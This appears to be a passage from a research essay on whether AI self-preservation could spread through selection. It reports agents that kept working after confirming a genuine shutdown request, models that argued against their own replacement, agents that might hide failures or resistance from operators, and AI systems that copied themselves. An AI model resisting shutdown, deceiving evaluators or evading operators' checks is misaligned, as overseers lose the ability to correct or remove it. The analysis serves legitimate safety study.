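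Researchers still disagree about how reliable this channel is. Nief and colleagues found that the effect vanished when they updated all of the student's weights instead of using LoRA, a common shortcut that trains only a small add-on. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did get transfer when they updated all the weights of a small model. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. In one setting, 50% of a student's answers named the wolf under the prompt used in training, but only 13% did without a prompt, compared with 9% for an untrained model.

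Tang and colleagues also tested how closely related the teacher and student have to be. When both started as the same model, 97% of the students gave the target animal a higher probability than any student in the control group did, and the median rise among these was 35 percentage points. When the two had different architectures, only 14% did, and the median rise was 2.5 points. A trait can therefore pass weakly between unrelated models, but it is much more likely to pass through successive models that share their starting weights.

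*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen et al., 2026) followed a trait through ten generations. The researchers trained a model to prefer owls, trained a fresh copy of the original model on number sequences the owl model generated, and repeated the step with each new model as the teacher. The owl model mentioned owls in every answer, the first generation trained from it did so in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth in 21.1%. From the first to the fifth generation, each model kept on average 86% of its predecessor's rate, and from the fifth to the tenth it kept 93%. If carriers lost a disposition at those rates, it would need an advantage of about 16% per generation at first, and later 7.5%, to avoid dying out. These figures may overstate inheritance, because the researchers chose two of their three lineages for the large share of their output that passed the filter.

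They also found that a model can inherit the trait without showing it in its answers. With the system prompt removed, the tenth-generation models mentioned owls in none of 180 answers, yet measurements of their internal activity still showed a shift toward the owl-loving teachers on every prompt. An auditor who tested such a model under the wrong prompt would conclude that the trait was gone.

In a broader test, *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy and misanthropy, then repeatedly trained a new model on the previous model's output, which this time could express the trait openly. With enough data, one trait held steady for at least 20 rounds. In most other cases traits held steady or faded, and in one set of 270 runs on generated documents, only 12 showed a clear increase in the trait.

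The exception was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Traits often grew stronger when each round continued from the previous round's weights. The preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original, so training reinforced whatever differed between the two models. Growth mostly stopped when each round began again from the original model. If a developer's updates reinforced self-preservation in the same way, the transmission term would be positive, and the disposition could grow without helping any agent survive.

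None of these traits is self-preservation, and a liking for owls has no downside for a model. However, there is direct evidence that training data can instill self-preservation. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) fine-tuned models on answers that treat continued operation as worth preserving, then tested them in 36 scenarios involving shutdown, replacement and similar threats. In one scenario, a model argued for its own survival clearly enough to score 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, although it neither refused nor deceived. If answers like these from one generation end up in the next generation's training data, they can pass on the disposition more easily than number sequences can.

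### Memory and instruction files

A replacement agent can also inherit text. Many agents store notes, user preferences and past experience in a memory that is separate from the model. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) advises operators to treat a model upgrade as a memory migration and to test the new model on the old memory. An operator who follows this advice replaces the model but keeps what the old one wrote.

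Stored text can strongly affect behaviour. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents memories that reflected traits such as impatience or a concern with cost, then set tasks where those traits were irrelevant. All eight models chose worse tool settings, at rates of 38% to 83%, compared with 5% to 12% when the memories were neutral. In one test reported in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), no model behaved unsafely without memory, but agents became less safe as they accumulated experience. In another test, an agent's safety held steady for many rounds and then collapsed at round 60. A new agent that reads its predecessor's memory therefore does not count as a fresh installation in the formula above, even if its weights come straight from the developer.

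Coding agents also read instruction files that stay in a project's folder when one agent replaces another. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) looked for the two main kinds, AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, in 22,854 popular and active software projects and found at least one in 26%. Agents write some of this text. About a quarter of the recorded changes to these files carried a coding agent's signature, which is probably an undercount because not all tools leave one.

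Project owners rarely use the same instructions, though. Only 3.4% of projects with instructions shared a paragraph word for word with the files of at least two other owners, and 1% had a near-duplicate of another owner's file. A line that discouraged agents from stopping would reach every later agent on the same project but few agents elsewhere. The disposition would spread much as it does when an agent is never removed, one slot at a time without compounding. The line might not last either, since people or agents had edited 82% of the instruction sets after creating them.

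Templates are a faster route. In 16% of projects with instructions, Zarzycki found signs of a command that generates the file automatically. If a widely used generator added such a line, it would appear in many projects at once, raising the fresh-carrier rate without any selection.

### How common is the disposition to begin with?

The most recent figures on shutdown come from Biyani and colleagues, who ran 63,000 tests on seven models and gave each agent a way to check that a shutdown request came from its operator. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of coding tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% on recordings of real developers' sessions. Rates for individual models ranged from zero to 11.7%, the highest being Qwen's. Some agents confirmed that the request was genuine and kept working anyway, often because they put the task first.

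These rates depend heavily on the set-up. On the command-line tasks, Claude Fable 5 always complied when it could check the request, but failed to comply 23% of the time when it couldn't. Part of this noncompliance is sensible caution. When Biyani and colleagues hid fake shutdown requests in the data that agents were working on, Fable 5 obeyed 1 of 32, while Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26. An operator who kept only the most obedient agents might end up with agents that any stranger could shut down.

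The 3.6% rate measures how often copies of the same few models express the behaviour, not the share of agents that carry the disposition at the start, which is what the calculation needs. In a company that runs only one of those models, that share depends on how its copies differ in memory, instructions and later training, which these tests do not measure. For a variant that arises by accident from such differences, a starting share of one in a million is plausible but only a guess.

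Differences between models are much larger. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026) tested 23 models on 1,000 scenarios in which a slightly better system might replace the one in use. Each model judged every scenario twice, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement. The self-preservation rate is the fraction of scenarios in which the model opposed the upgrade in the first role but recommended it in the second. This rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4, and was above 40% for 13 of the 23 models. The models were only making recommendations, and some may have been playing the part they were given. Still, if the population is the set of models on the market, the disposition is already common, so the long wait for it to spread from one in a million agents does not apply.

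The same results allow a rough test of inheritance, because nineteen of the models have at least one relative on the list, such as another version of GPT-5 or of Llama. In an illustrative calculation, a standard analysis of variance attributes about a quarter of the variation in these models' rates to family. Almost all of that comes from the two Claude models, which both score low, and without them relatives are no more alike than unrelated models. Two versions of Qwen3-30B that share a base model scored 76.6% and 33.2%, and the rate rose from 20.3% in GPT-5.1-Chat to 61.3% in GPT-5.2-Chat. Selection with a 1% advantage would need about 184 periods to raise a disposition's share of the population over that same range.

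## Does self-preservation help an agent spread?

Even if a disposition passes faithfully to an agent's successors, it spreads only if its carriers have an advantage (s > 0). For a tendency to avoid shutdown, s depends on both the direct effect of the agent's conduct and how operators respond. Hendrycks writes that an AI that does not preserve itself is less likely to propagate "by definition", but that definition covers only the direct effect.

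In the example company, a group of 1,000 ordinary agents loses 100 each month, and a group of 1,000 resistant agents loses 91 because nine escape. Suppose the operator notices one of the nine and deletes it, along with eight other resistant agents copied from the same source. The resistant group has then also lost 100, so its advantage, s, is zero. If the operator deletes 20 others instead of eight, s is about −1.3%.

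### Reasons to expect an advantage

Hendrycks describes several ways an agent could make its operator reluctant or unable to switch it off. It could argue that an easy off-switch makes it less reliable. People could come to depend on it for their success or basic needs, or it could become part of a power grid or a financial system. Each lowers the removal rate and so adds to the persistence advantage, e.

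Other traits on his list lead operators to install more copies. An agent that gains resources and influence is better at achieving its owner's goals, which encourages adoption. It might also persuade other people to adopt it. Where users can't check an agent's work, one that only appears useful may be adopted as readily as one that is useful. The copying advantage, a, is the proportion by which carriers' copying rate exceeds that of other agents.

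The two advantages can have opposite signs. The resistant agents in the example have a 1% advantage only because the company copies all surviving agents equally often. If it copied resistant agents 10% less often, perhaps because they are slightly harder to work with, the advantage would disappear. If it copied them 20% less often, they would have a 1% disadvantage.

Hendrycks expects competition to stop developers from selecting against harmful traits. He points out that people could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Today's deep learning systems are far more opaque, but developers adopted them anyway because they performed better. This is good evidence that buyers will give up transparency for performance, but weaker evidence that they will accept resistance to shutdown, which doesn't benefit them unless it comes with better performance.

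### Selection by breeders

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but deny that this shows which traits will spread. They use Godfrey-Smith's idea of a Darwinian space, whose dimensions measure how closely a population resembles a textbook case of natural selection. These include how faithfully traits are copied, how smoothly fitness changes as traits change, and how far success depends on an individual's own features. Textbook cases have accurate but imperfect copying and plenty of variation. Most computer viruses are marginal cases because they reproduce without varying.

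By these measures, AI development is some way from the textbook case. Developers borrow from their competitors, which mixes the lines of descent, and they sometimes replace a whole design instead of adjusting it. The difference Boudry and Friederich emphasize most is that intelligent people choose both the changes and which designs survive.

They compare this to domestication, which biologists usually define by human control of reproduction. Many dog breeds are meek and obedient because breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Aggression was heritable and affected reproduction, as Lewontin requires, but it reduced the number of offspring. Developers can likewise be expected to weed out AI systems that show signs of selfishness or deceit, which puts such systems at a disadvantage.

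Market competition does not have to reverse this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety, regulators enforce standards and an airline with a bad record loses business. Boudry and Friederich note that the Lockerbie bombing of 1988, which exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. The comparison works best for failures that everyone can see. Nobody investigates an agent that stays in service a week longer than it should have, and a 1% advantage could consist entirely of such cases.

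Whether domestication produces docility depends on what the breeders want. Boudry and Friederich point out that people have bred dogs to fight, and that an army could breed AI systems for lethality while keeping full control of their reproduction.

Some traits that breeders want may themselves be self-preserving in the sense used here. Boudry and Friederich mention the cocker spaniel, whose genes one could describe as manipulating people into making more spaniels. They find that description gratuitous, since people simply like floppy ears. They seem right about motives, but the growth calculation doesn't involve motives. If users keep friendly agents longer than equally competent unfriendly ones, friendliness has a positive s. So although domestication gives good reason to expect selection against open defiance, it could easily favor charm.

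Their reassurance is also conditional. If AI systems copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing time and money over many generations, Boudry and Friederich would expect them to evolve drives for self-preservation and dominance, and to resist being switched off. They call this "going feral", as domestic animals do when they escape human control and breed on their own.

### GPT-4o and the attachment of users

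The best-known case of users delaying a model's retirement is GPT-4o. OpenAI released it in May 2024 and removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Many users protested, some because they missed its warmth, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI removed it again in February 2026.

By those dates, GPT-4o lasted 21 months in ChatGPT instead of 15. If the protests account for the whole difference, they had the same effect as cutting its removal rate by 29%. The case shows that users' attachment can postpone a model's retirement, but it isn't enough to estimate an average value for e, because other models may have had devoted users and still been retired on schedule without attracting attention.

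The delay also protected every copy of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, so it is evidence about competition between models rather than between copies of one model. It provides little evidence about inheritance, because a developer might imitate a popular model's manner in the next model, or might avoid it after finding that it makes a model hard to retire. If developers did neither, a 29% lower removal rate would multiply the odds of such models by 1.4 and then have no further effect, as with the fresh installations described earlier.

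### How much can breeders see?

Müller and colleagues think the comparison with domestication is falsely reassuring. Farmers bred animals for traits such as fur colour or the taste of their milk, which had no bearing on whether people could control them. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, and people can control animals because people have more of it. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming any harder to control. But a chess program cannot interfere with its own deletion. An agent that can edit files and run commands sometimes can, and in shutdown tests by Biyani and colleagues, some agents kept working even after confirming that the shutdown request was genuine.

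The two sides also disagree about whether selection by many people still counts as breeding. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. Müller and colleagues argue that this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology", since users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions last. Even if the original developer selects for docility, a platform that later uses the model may select for engagement or for the ability to evade filters. Boudry replies that dog breeds also came from thousands of independent breeders, who bred for different traits. On this view, having many people select AI systems for different purposes makes it less likely that all the systems will converge on selfishness.

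That is a good argument about traits on which selectors disagree, but it has less force when a trait has the same effect whatever they want. A hobbyist with a chatty companion and a firm with an accurate bookkeeping agent want different things, but both will put off replacing an agent if doing so takes a weekend of work.

In their reply, Müller and colleagues stress that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, which limits how well they can test for rare, catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, concedes the risk but observes that dog breeders managed for millennia without understanding genetics. Rare behaviour is harder to judge, though, because a breeder sees a dog's temperament every day, while an agent may face a real shutdown only once. If an agent resists in 1 of every 1,000 shutdowns, an evaluator who runs 1,000 independent tests has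 a 37% chance of seeing no resistance.

Boudry adds that a deployed language model gains nothing by deception, because its future propagation doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. But a model that developers judge on test scores before release could gain by deceiving them during testing, although he is right that developers usually retrain models they catch doing this. His claim is harder to accept for individual agents in a company that keeps the ones with the best reports, because an agent that conceals a failure may well outlast one that admits it.

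Imperfect control can even favour the carriers that are hardest to find. Müller and colleagues compare it to antibiotics, which promote resistance in the bacteria they fail to kill. Suppose 99% of carriers resist shutdown openly and 1% do so in ways the operator can't detect. The operator's checks give the open carriers a disadvantage of 5% per period, while the hidden ones keep an advantage of 1%. After 75 periods, half of the remaining carriers are hidden. The checks appear to be working because the total number of carriers has fallen sharply, but from then on most carriers are hidden and still spreading.

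Boudry and Friederich object that deception would have to build up gradually over many generations without provoking an effective response from designers. Blatant deception would probably provoke one, but a hidden advantage of 1% gives designers little to respond to. Boudry accepts the antibiotic argument for AI systems that have gone feral, and thinks it plausible that some eventually will, by accident or through malice. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted for decades without a catastrophe.

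The remaining disagreement is largely about how close that situation is. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. They do not attribute these abilities to evolution, but say that the abilities make it possible. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they recommend that people keep absolute, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems. Boudry also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Both sides therefore expect s to favour self-preservation more when operators no longer decide which agents to copy.

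### A trait that nobody selected

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows how a selection rule can spread a trait that the rule's designers neither rewarded nor penalized. The experiment gave populations of 20 agents an arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. Each began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 units for a wrong answer. In the other, they paid one unit for each token (a short piece of text) they wrote and nothing for mistakes. The experimenters replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, whose prompt the model created by rewriting that of one of the five most profitable survivors.

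The agents never learned the payment rule or their own results, so they could not plan around either. Even so, average accuracy over ten runs rose from 37% to 94% in the market that fined mistakes. In the market that charged for tokens, it fell from 37% to 10%, and the average answer shrank from 309 tokens to 160. In a comparison group where the experimenters removed agents at random, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, but the change was not statistically significant. The fall in accuracy therefore came from selection rather than from a bias in how the model rewrote prompts.

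Selection for short answers also selected for wrong ones, even though nobody had rewarded wrong answers, because agents that wrote less were less accurate. The correlation between length and accuracy was 0.82 across all agents. Writing less gave agents a large survival advantage. Under the payment rule, an agent that always used 309 tokens would lose 209 units a round and go bankrupt in the fifth round, while one that always used 160 would last until the seventeenth. In eight of the ten runs in this market, all 20 final agents descended from a single founder after only about 50 replacements.

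Pilgrim and colleagues did not test self-preservation, but it could spread in the same indirect way. If agents that skip a check for shutdown messages finish their work more cheaply, a company that keeps its cheapest agents will favour the ones that miss those messages. The most careful workers could equally be the most obedient. The sign of s would depend on how performance at work correlates with obedience to shutdown, which the company had probably never measured. A real company would soon notice that 90% of its sums were wrong and change the rule, but its agents' daily work doesn't show how they respond to shutdown.

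### Help after a shared failure

Operators can also affect s by choosing what to rebuild after a failure, which is the central idea of Lo and Zhao's model of competition between aligned and self-directed instances. In the model, each AI generation is either normal or has a failure that hits a whole lineage at once, such as a flaw in its shared weights or the loss of its hardware. Helping humans slows growth in normal generations, but it is an advantage after a failure if humans prefer to restore the systems that helped them.

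Let Q be the probability of a shared failure in each generation, and L the fraction of its growth resources that an aligned instance gives up. Humans restore an aligned instance with probability T, their targeting accuracy, and a self-directed one with probability 1 − T. If T = 1, they never restore a self-directed instance, and if T = 0.5, they can't tell the two apart. H is the lineage's capacity to restore itself, as a fraction of the capacity that humans supply.

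A lineage passes on an aligned share, f, which is the fraction of its instances that help. The simplest case has perfect targeting and no self-restoration. A normal generation then multiplies the lineage by an amount proportional to 1 − Lf, and a failure multiplies it by an amount proportional to f, because only the aligned instances return. Apart from a constant, the average growth in the logarithm of the lineage's size is

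Q ln(f) + (1 − Q) ln(1 − Lf)

A lineage does best in the long run when its aligned share, f, equals Q/L, where Q is the fraction of generations in which failures occur and L is the fraction by which helping reduces growth. If failures occur in 2% of generations and helping reduces growth by 10%, the best aligned share is 20%. A wholly self-directed lineage grows fastest in normal generations, but the first failure wipes it out. A wholly aligned lineage survives failures but grows 10% less in every normal generation.

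With imperfect targeting and some self-restoration, the favoured share becomes

f = Q/L − (1 − Q)(1 − T + H)/(2T − 1)

The formula holds for T above 0.5 when humans help only after failures. Selection favours no alignment if the result is below 0 and full alignment if it is above 1.

Aligned share that selection favours, when failures occur in 2% of generations and helping costs 10% (illustrative calculations from Lo and Zhao's formula):

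| Targeting accuracy (T) | No self-restoration | Self-restoration at 10% of human capacity | Self-restoration at 20% of human capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% | 0 |
| 90% | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Alignment disappears quickly as humans make more mistakes in targeting their help, because self-directed instances then get some of that help without giving anything up for it. Even with perfect targeting, alignment disappears once AI can restore itself at slightly more than a fifth of human capacity.

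Human gratitude that benefits all AI systems does not favour aligned instances. If aligned AI makes humanity richer and better at repairing all AI systems, self-directed instances benefit just as much and still avoid the growth penalty of alignment. Rewards in normal times can work if humans direct them accurately to aligned instances. Full alignment is favoured when the reward multiplied by 2T − 1, where T is that accuracy, is at least as large as the growth penalty. With 90% accuracy and a 10% penalty, the reward must be worth at least 12.5% of an instance's normal growth.

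Growth in the number of AI instances can undo the arrangement even if the technology stays the same. In one version of the model, humans have a fixed total capacity for restoration, so each instance receives less help as the AI population grows. If self-restoration starts at 5% of the human help available to each instance, a fourfold increase in the population raises that ratio to 20%. With perfect targeting and the same costs as before, the aligned share that selection favours falls from 15% to 0.4%. A lineage may also put resources into restoring itself. Once those resources protect it more than the same amount used to help humans would, selection switches entirely to self-reliance instead of settling on a mixture.

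Aligning only some AI activity may also not be enough. Lo and Zhao calculate the share that must be aligned for humans to survive as AI becomes very abundant relative to them. If aligned activity does as much good as self-directed activity does harm, and human population growth is otherwise negligible, that share is more than half, so a favoured share of 20% is far too small.

For the company in the example, targeting is probably a more immediate problem than self-restoration. After an outage, its engineers decide what to restart, but they are likely to begin with the services customers pay for. That would favour helpful agents only to the extent that the agents earning money are also the helpful ones.

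### When the advantage depends on the share

So far s has been constant, but operators may ignore a nuisance that affects 1 agent in 1,000 and investigate one that affects 1 in 20. Suppose, as an illustration, that the carriers' advantage falls as their share rises:

s = 0.05 − 0.5p

Carriers have an advantage of almost 5% while they are rare, 2.5% when they make up 5% of the population, and none at 10%, so their share stops growing there. Above 10%, their advantage becomes negative and the share falls back. Near 10%, the gap between the share and 10% halves about every 15 periods.

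This limit has almost no visible effect early on. Starting from one in a million, carriers reach 1% of the population after about 191 periods, compared with 189 if their advantage had stayed at 5%. But after 283 periods they have reached only 9%, whereas a constant advantage would have brought them to half. An analyst who measured the advantage while carriers were below 1% would therefore overestimate how fast they would spread next.

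A shrinking advantage doesn't always stop the spread. With s = 0.05 − 0.04p, carriers still have an advantage of 1% when they are nearly the whole population, so they take over, but more slowly. The operator's response keeps their share low only if it grows enough to cancel the whole advantage while carriers are still uncommon.

The opposite case arises if carriers help one another. An agent that reviews other agents' work, for example, might recommend keeping those that share its disposition. A lone carrier gets no such help and may only attract suspicion. One simple version is

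s = −0.01 + 0.1p

Here carriers have a 1% disadvantage when they are very rare, break even at 10% of the population, and have a 4% advantage at 50%. A disposition that starts at one in a million dies out. One that starts at 20% has a 1% advantage at first and reaches 50% in about 69 periods. If its advantage stayed at 1%, this would take about twice as long.

Lo and Zhao find a threshold of this kind among the humans in their model. Checking which AI systems deserve help takes effort, and people who don't check can still share the benefit. If everyone benefits equally, those who check do worse than those who don't, and the practice dies out. If those who check keep part of the benefit, the practice can survive, but only when enough people already check to make alignment worthwhile for AI.

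For agents, a threshold protects against rare accidents much better than against a bad release. If a developer installs a new version in a fifth of a company's slots and every copy carries the disposition, the share starts above the threshold before selection acts. Carriers can also be rare overall but common within a team. If agents help only members of their own team, and the company copies whole teams, two carriers in a team of ten make up 20% of the group in which they help each other.

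## How many turnover periods does AI deployment allow?

The number of turnover periods in an AI deployment depends on what the operator is replacing. A disposition with a 10% advantage needs about 145 turnover periods to grow from one in a million to half the population. If the population consists of agent runs that each last an hour, 145 periods take six days. If it consists of released model versions, which typically last a year and a half, 145 periods take about 220 years.

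Neither figure is a forecast. Hourly runs turn over quickly, but most pass nothing on to the next run. Model versions may pass weights or training data to a successor, but a decade allows very few generations of them.

### Lifetimes as periods

The company in the running example uses a month as its period, although an ordinary agent there lasts ten months on average. Any period gives the same result if the advantage is measured over that period. An advantage of 1% a month is about 10.5% per ten months, and the 694 months that carriers need to go from 1 in 1,000 to half the population are about 69 lifetimes. The figures below use one typical lifetime as the period because this makes levels easier to compare.

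There is also a limit, measured in lifetimes, to how fast resistance to shutdown can spread. Suppose an operator removes agents steadily and fills each gap with a copy of a running agent. At most, resistance keeps carriers from ever being removed. The ratio of carriers to other agents then multiplies by about 2.72 in each ordinary lifetime, an advantage of 172%, and carriers grow from one in a million to half the population in 13.8 lifetimes. That is 14 hours for hourly runs and 21 years for model versions. Only a copying advantage, which has no such limit, could make the spread faster.

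Turnover at five levels (lifetimes from the sources discussed below, except the one-hour run, which is an assumption):

| Level | Typical lifetime | Periods per year | What can pass to the successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single run or conversation | 1 hour | 8,760 | Nothing, unless the run saves a file |
| Long-lived agent with memory | 5 days to 15 months | 0.8 to 73 | Memory and instruction files, if the operator copies them |
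| Fine-tuned variant | 9 months | 1.3 | Weights, or only training data if the base model changes |
| Released model version | 18 months | 0.7 | Weights in some cases, data and training methods |
| Pretraining generation | 13 to 29 months | 0.4 to 0.9 | Data and methods, but not weights |

### Runs and conversations

Public data on the length of agent runs are scarce. The closest measurement comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) covers 15,082 accounts over 12 days and reports a median of 2.48 minutes between an account's first and last visible action. About 41% of accounts lasted at least an hour, and 24% lasted at least a day. But 46% acted only once, which counts as a lifetime of zero, so the median mostly reflects agents that somebody tried briefly. Public posts also don't show whether an agent kept working elsewhere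 or whether a person was operating the account.

A new run normally starts with an empty conversation and the same weights and instructions as the last one. Anything specific to the previous run disappears unless that run saved it to a file.

Even a saved file does not produce selection by itself. An agent that runs every hour and reads its own notes goes through 8,760 runs a year, but they all belong to one lineage in one slot. Its behaviour may drift a long way over those runs, but its disposition spreads to other slots only if somebody copies the notes to other agents.

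Selection at this speed needs an operator or program that compares runs and copies something from the better ones. The market simulation by Pilgrim and colleagues worked this way, and in the market that charged for text, one founder's descendants usually took over within about two and a half lifetimes per slot. So takeovers can be very fast when a quick cycle includes inheritance, at least in a small population with a large advantage.

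### Agents that keep a memory

An agent that lasts for months consists largely of files. Moltbook's agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source framework. An owner configures an OpenClaw agent through several text files, and optional memory files carry context forward (*Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?*, 2026). The underlying model may be Claude, GPT, Gemini or a combination, so an owner can presumably change the model and keep the agent.

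Lifetimes at this level vary greatly. Most active agents on Moltbook soon stopped. *Form Without Function* (2026) counts 53,809 agents above a minimum level of activity, and 92.7% of them had become inactive before data collection ended.

Software projects keep their agents much longer. In *GHAgentCI*, Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues (2026) searched the histories of more than 196,000 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They found 6,345 projects with automated workflows that call a coding agent, for example to review each proposed change. They estimate that 10% of these projects drop their agents within a month, 20% within three months and 44% within a year. If removals continue at the pace of months four to twelve, half the projects will have dropped their agents after about 15 months.

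The monthly removal rate falls with an agent's age, from 10% in the first month to about 4% after the third. This could happen because agents become harder to remove as people come to depend on them. It could also happen without any agent becoming harder to remove, if some projects were a poor match from the start and dropped their agents early. The second explanation requires no self-preservation, and these data can't distinguish between the two.

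Ogenrwot and colleagues measured how long a project keeps any agent, so a project that swaps one agent for another counts as continuous. They read workflow files rather than records of runs, so a project that moves its agent to a shared workflow elsewhere may look as if it had stopped using one. Individual agents could therefore last less or more than 15 months. The workflow files average about ten recorded versions each, so a later agent's instructions may differ considerably from the originals.

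Privately run model servers have lifetimes at the short end of the range. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned the internet every day for a year to find exposed servers running Ollama, a program that lets people run language models on their own machines. They found 152,137 addresses. The median address was active on five days, 26% appeared on a single day, and 10% appeared on at least 90 days. A server that receives a new address counts as a new server, so the true lifetimes are probably longer. The servers may or may not have an agent with a memory attached.

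Software versions lasted longer than the addresses they ran on. The median version of Ollama was in use on 114 days. Owners seldom updated a running server. For five known security flaws, they upgraded only 0.4% to 2.9% of the affected addresses in place. Safer versions spread mainly because old addresses disappeared and new ones arrived with newer software. Xu and colleagues also found that new addresses kept running the same common models and versions. These look like fresh installations, so 73 such replacements a year would do little to spread a disposition that arose on one server.

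An agent's memory is imperfect even within its own life. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) ran agents with ten kinds of memory system through 50 to 200 sessions each. Every session added to the memory or rewrote it, and accuracy declined overall even though the model's weights never changed. Systems that summarise their history can drop details with each rewrite. The study tested memory for facts about users and projects, and nobody knows whether a disposition would fade faster or slower. A general habit reflected in many notes might well survive a summary that omits a phone number.

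### Fine-tuned variants

A fine-tuned variant on an AI company's own platform cannot last longer than its base model. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned variants on the same schedule as their base models. If customers create variants at a steady rate over a base model's life, the average variant lasts half as long as the base model, or about nine months for a typical one. A customer who wants to continue must then fine-tune a different base model, perhaps on the same examples but without the old weights.

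OpenAI is also ending self-serve fine-tuning. From 6 January 2027, even customers who actively use it will no longer be able to train new variants. Existing variants will keep running until their base models shut down, so this population will lose variants without gaining new ones.

Open-weight models have no shutdown date, because anyone with a copy of the weights can keep using them, but their family trees tend to be shallow. Laufer and colleagues give the example of IBM's Granite 3.1, which had 146 recorded descendants on Hugging Face. Only two of its 18 direct children had children of their own, and the whole tree spanned five generations. A disposition with a 10% advantage per generation would multiply its odds by less than 1.5 over the four steps from the base model to the fifth generation.

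Each of those few steps may preserve most of the parent model. In about 151,000 parent-child pairs, *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) found that children kept on average 98.2% of the parent's configuration settings, by name, and 88.4% of its descriptive tags. Much of this reuse is quantization, which stores the same weights at lower precision to save memory. A quantized model is nearly a copy of its parent, so most dispositions would presumably survive. But a fine-tuned child may share nearly all of its parent's settings and tags and still act quite differently.

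### How long does a released model last?

Companies release most models as dated snapshots, which they leave unchanged and later withdraw. OpenAI's *Deprecations* and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* list the dates when snapshots shut down on the API, the interface that other companies' programs use to access the models. The time from the date in a snapshot's name to its shutdown is a reasonable measure of its lifespan.

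Lifetimes of selected snapshots:

| Snapshot | Shutdown | Days |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0613 | 23 October 2026 | 1,228 |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 23 October 2026 | 893 |
| claude-3-opus-20240229 | 5 January 2026 | 676 |
| o3-2025-04-16 | 11 December 2026 | 604 |
| gpt-5-2025-08-07 | 11 December 2026 | 491 |
| claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 | 30 November 2026 | 427 |
| claude-sonnet-4-20250514 | 15 June 2026 | 397 |
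| claude-3-7-sonnet-20250219 | 19 February 2026 | 365 |

A fuller sample consists of every dated snapshot of a general-purpose text model with a shutdown date in 2026, 17 from OpenAI and eight from Anthropic. The median lifetime is 557 days overall, 604 for OpenAI and 412 for Anthropic.

This sample leaves out previews and specialised variants, which tend to be retired sooner. The chat version of GPT-5.3, for example, lasted 160 days. The sample also leaves out other companies' models, open-weight models and every model still running without a 2026 shutdown date. Some of those will turn out to be long-lived, so the true median for all releases could be higher.

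A model's shutdown date may not mark when it leaves the population. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of retired models and hopes to make past models available again. Use can also collapse long before the shutdown. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, only 0.1% of daily users still relied on it, according to Tech Digest's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o and other older ChatGPT models in February 2026* (2026). If a model's share of the population means its share of use, GPT-4o had nearly vanished while it was still available.

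Heavily used models seem to last longer than the median. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) matched 5,242 biomedical papers with the models they used. The median time from a paper's publication to the model's retirement was 538 days, nearly as long as the whole life of the median snapshot. Much of that length is due to GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which stayed available unusually long and account for about 42% of the mentions. Their popularity may have kept them available, but a model that is available for longer also has more time to appear in papers.

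The shutdown dates suggest that models have little chance to affect their own removal. Fifteen of OpenAI's 17 shutdowns fall on two days, and the snapshots in the October group were between 555 and 1,228 days old. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 each lasted exactly 365 days. The companies appear to retire models on a schedule, and Anthropic says it retires them to free capacity for new ones. An agent can't change such a schedule by hiding its records or arguing with its operator. User demand can change it, as the protests over GPT-4o showed, so any persistence advantage at this level probably has to come from popularity.

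### Are model lifetimes getting shorter?

If lifetimes are shrinking, more periods will fit into the coming years than the current figures imply. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tested whether they are shrinking, using 62 language models and 108,514 scientific papers that cite them. A language model classified each citing sentence as a background mention or actual use in the research, which left 22,504 papers that used one of the models. Trišović then fitted a curve to each model's yearly use to estimate its time to peak, which is the age at which use is highest, and its lifespan, which is how long use stays above half of that peak.

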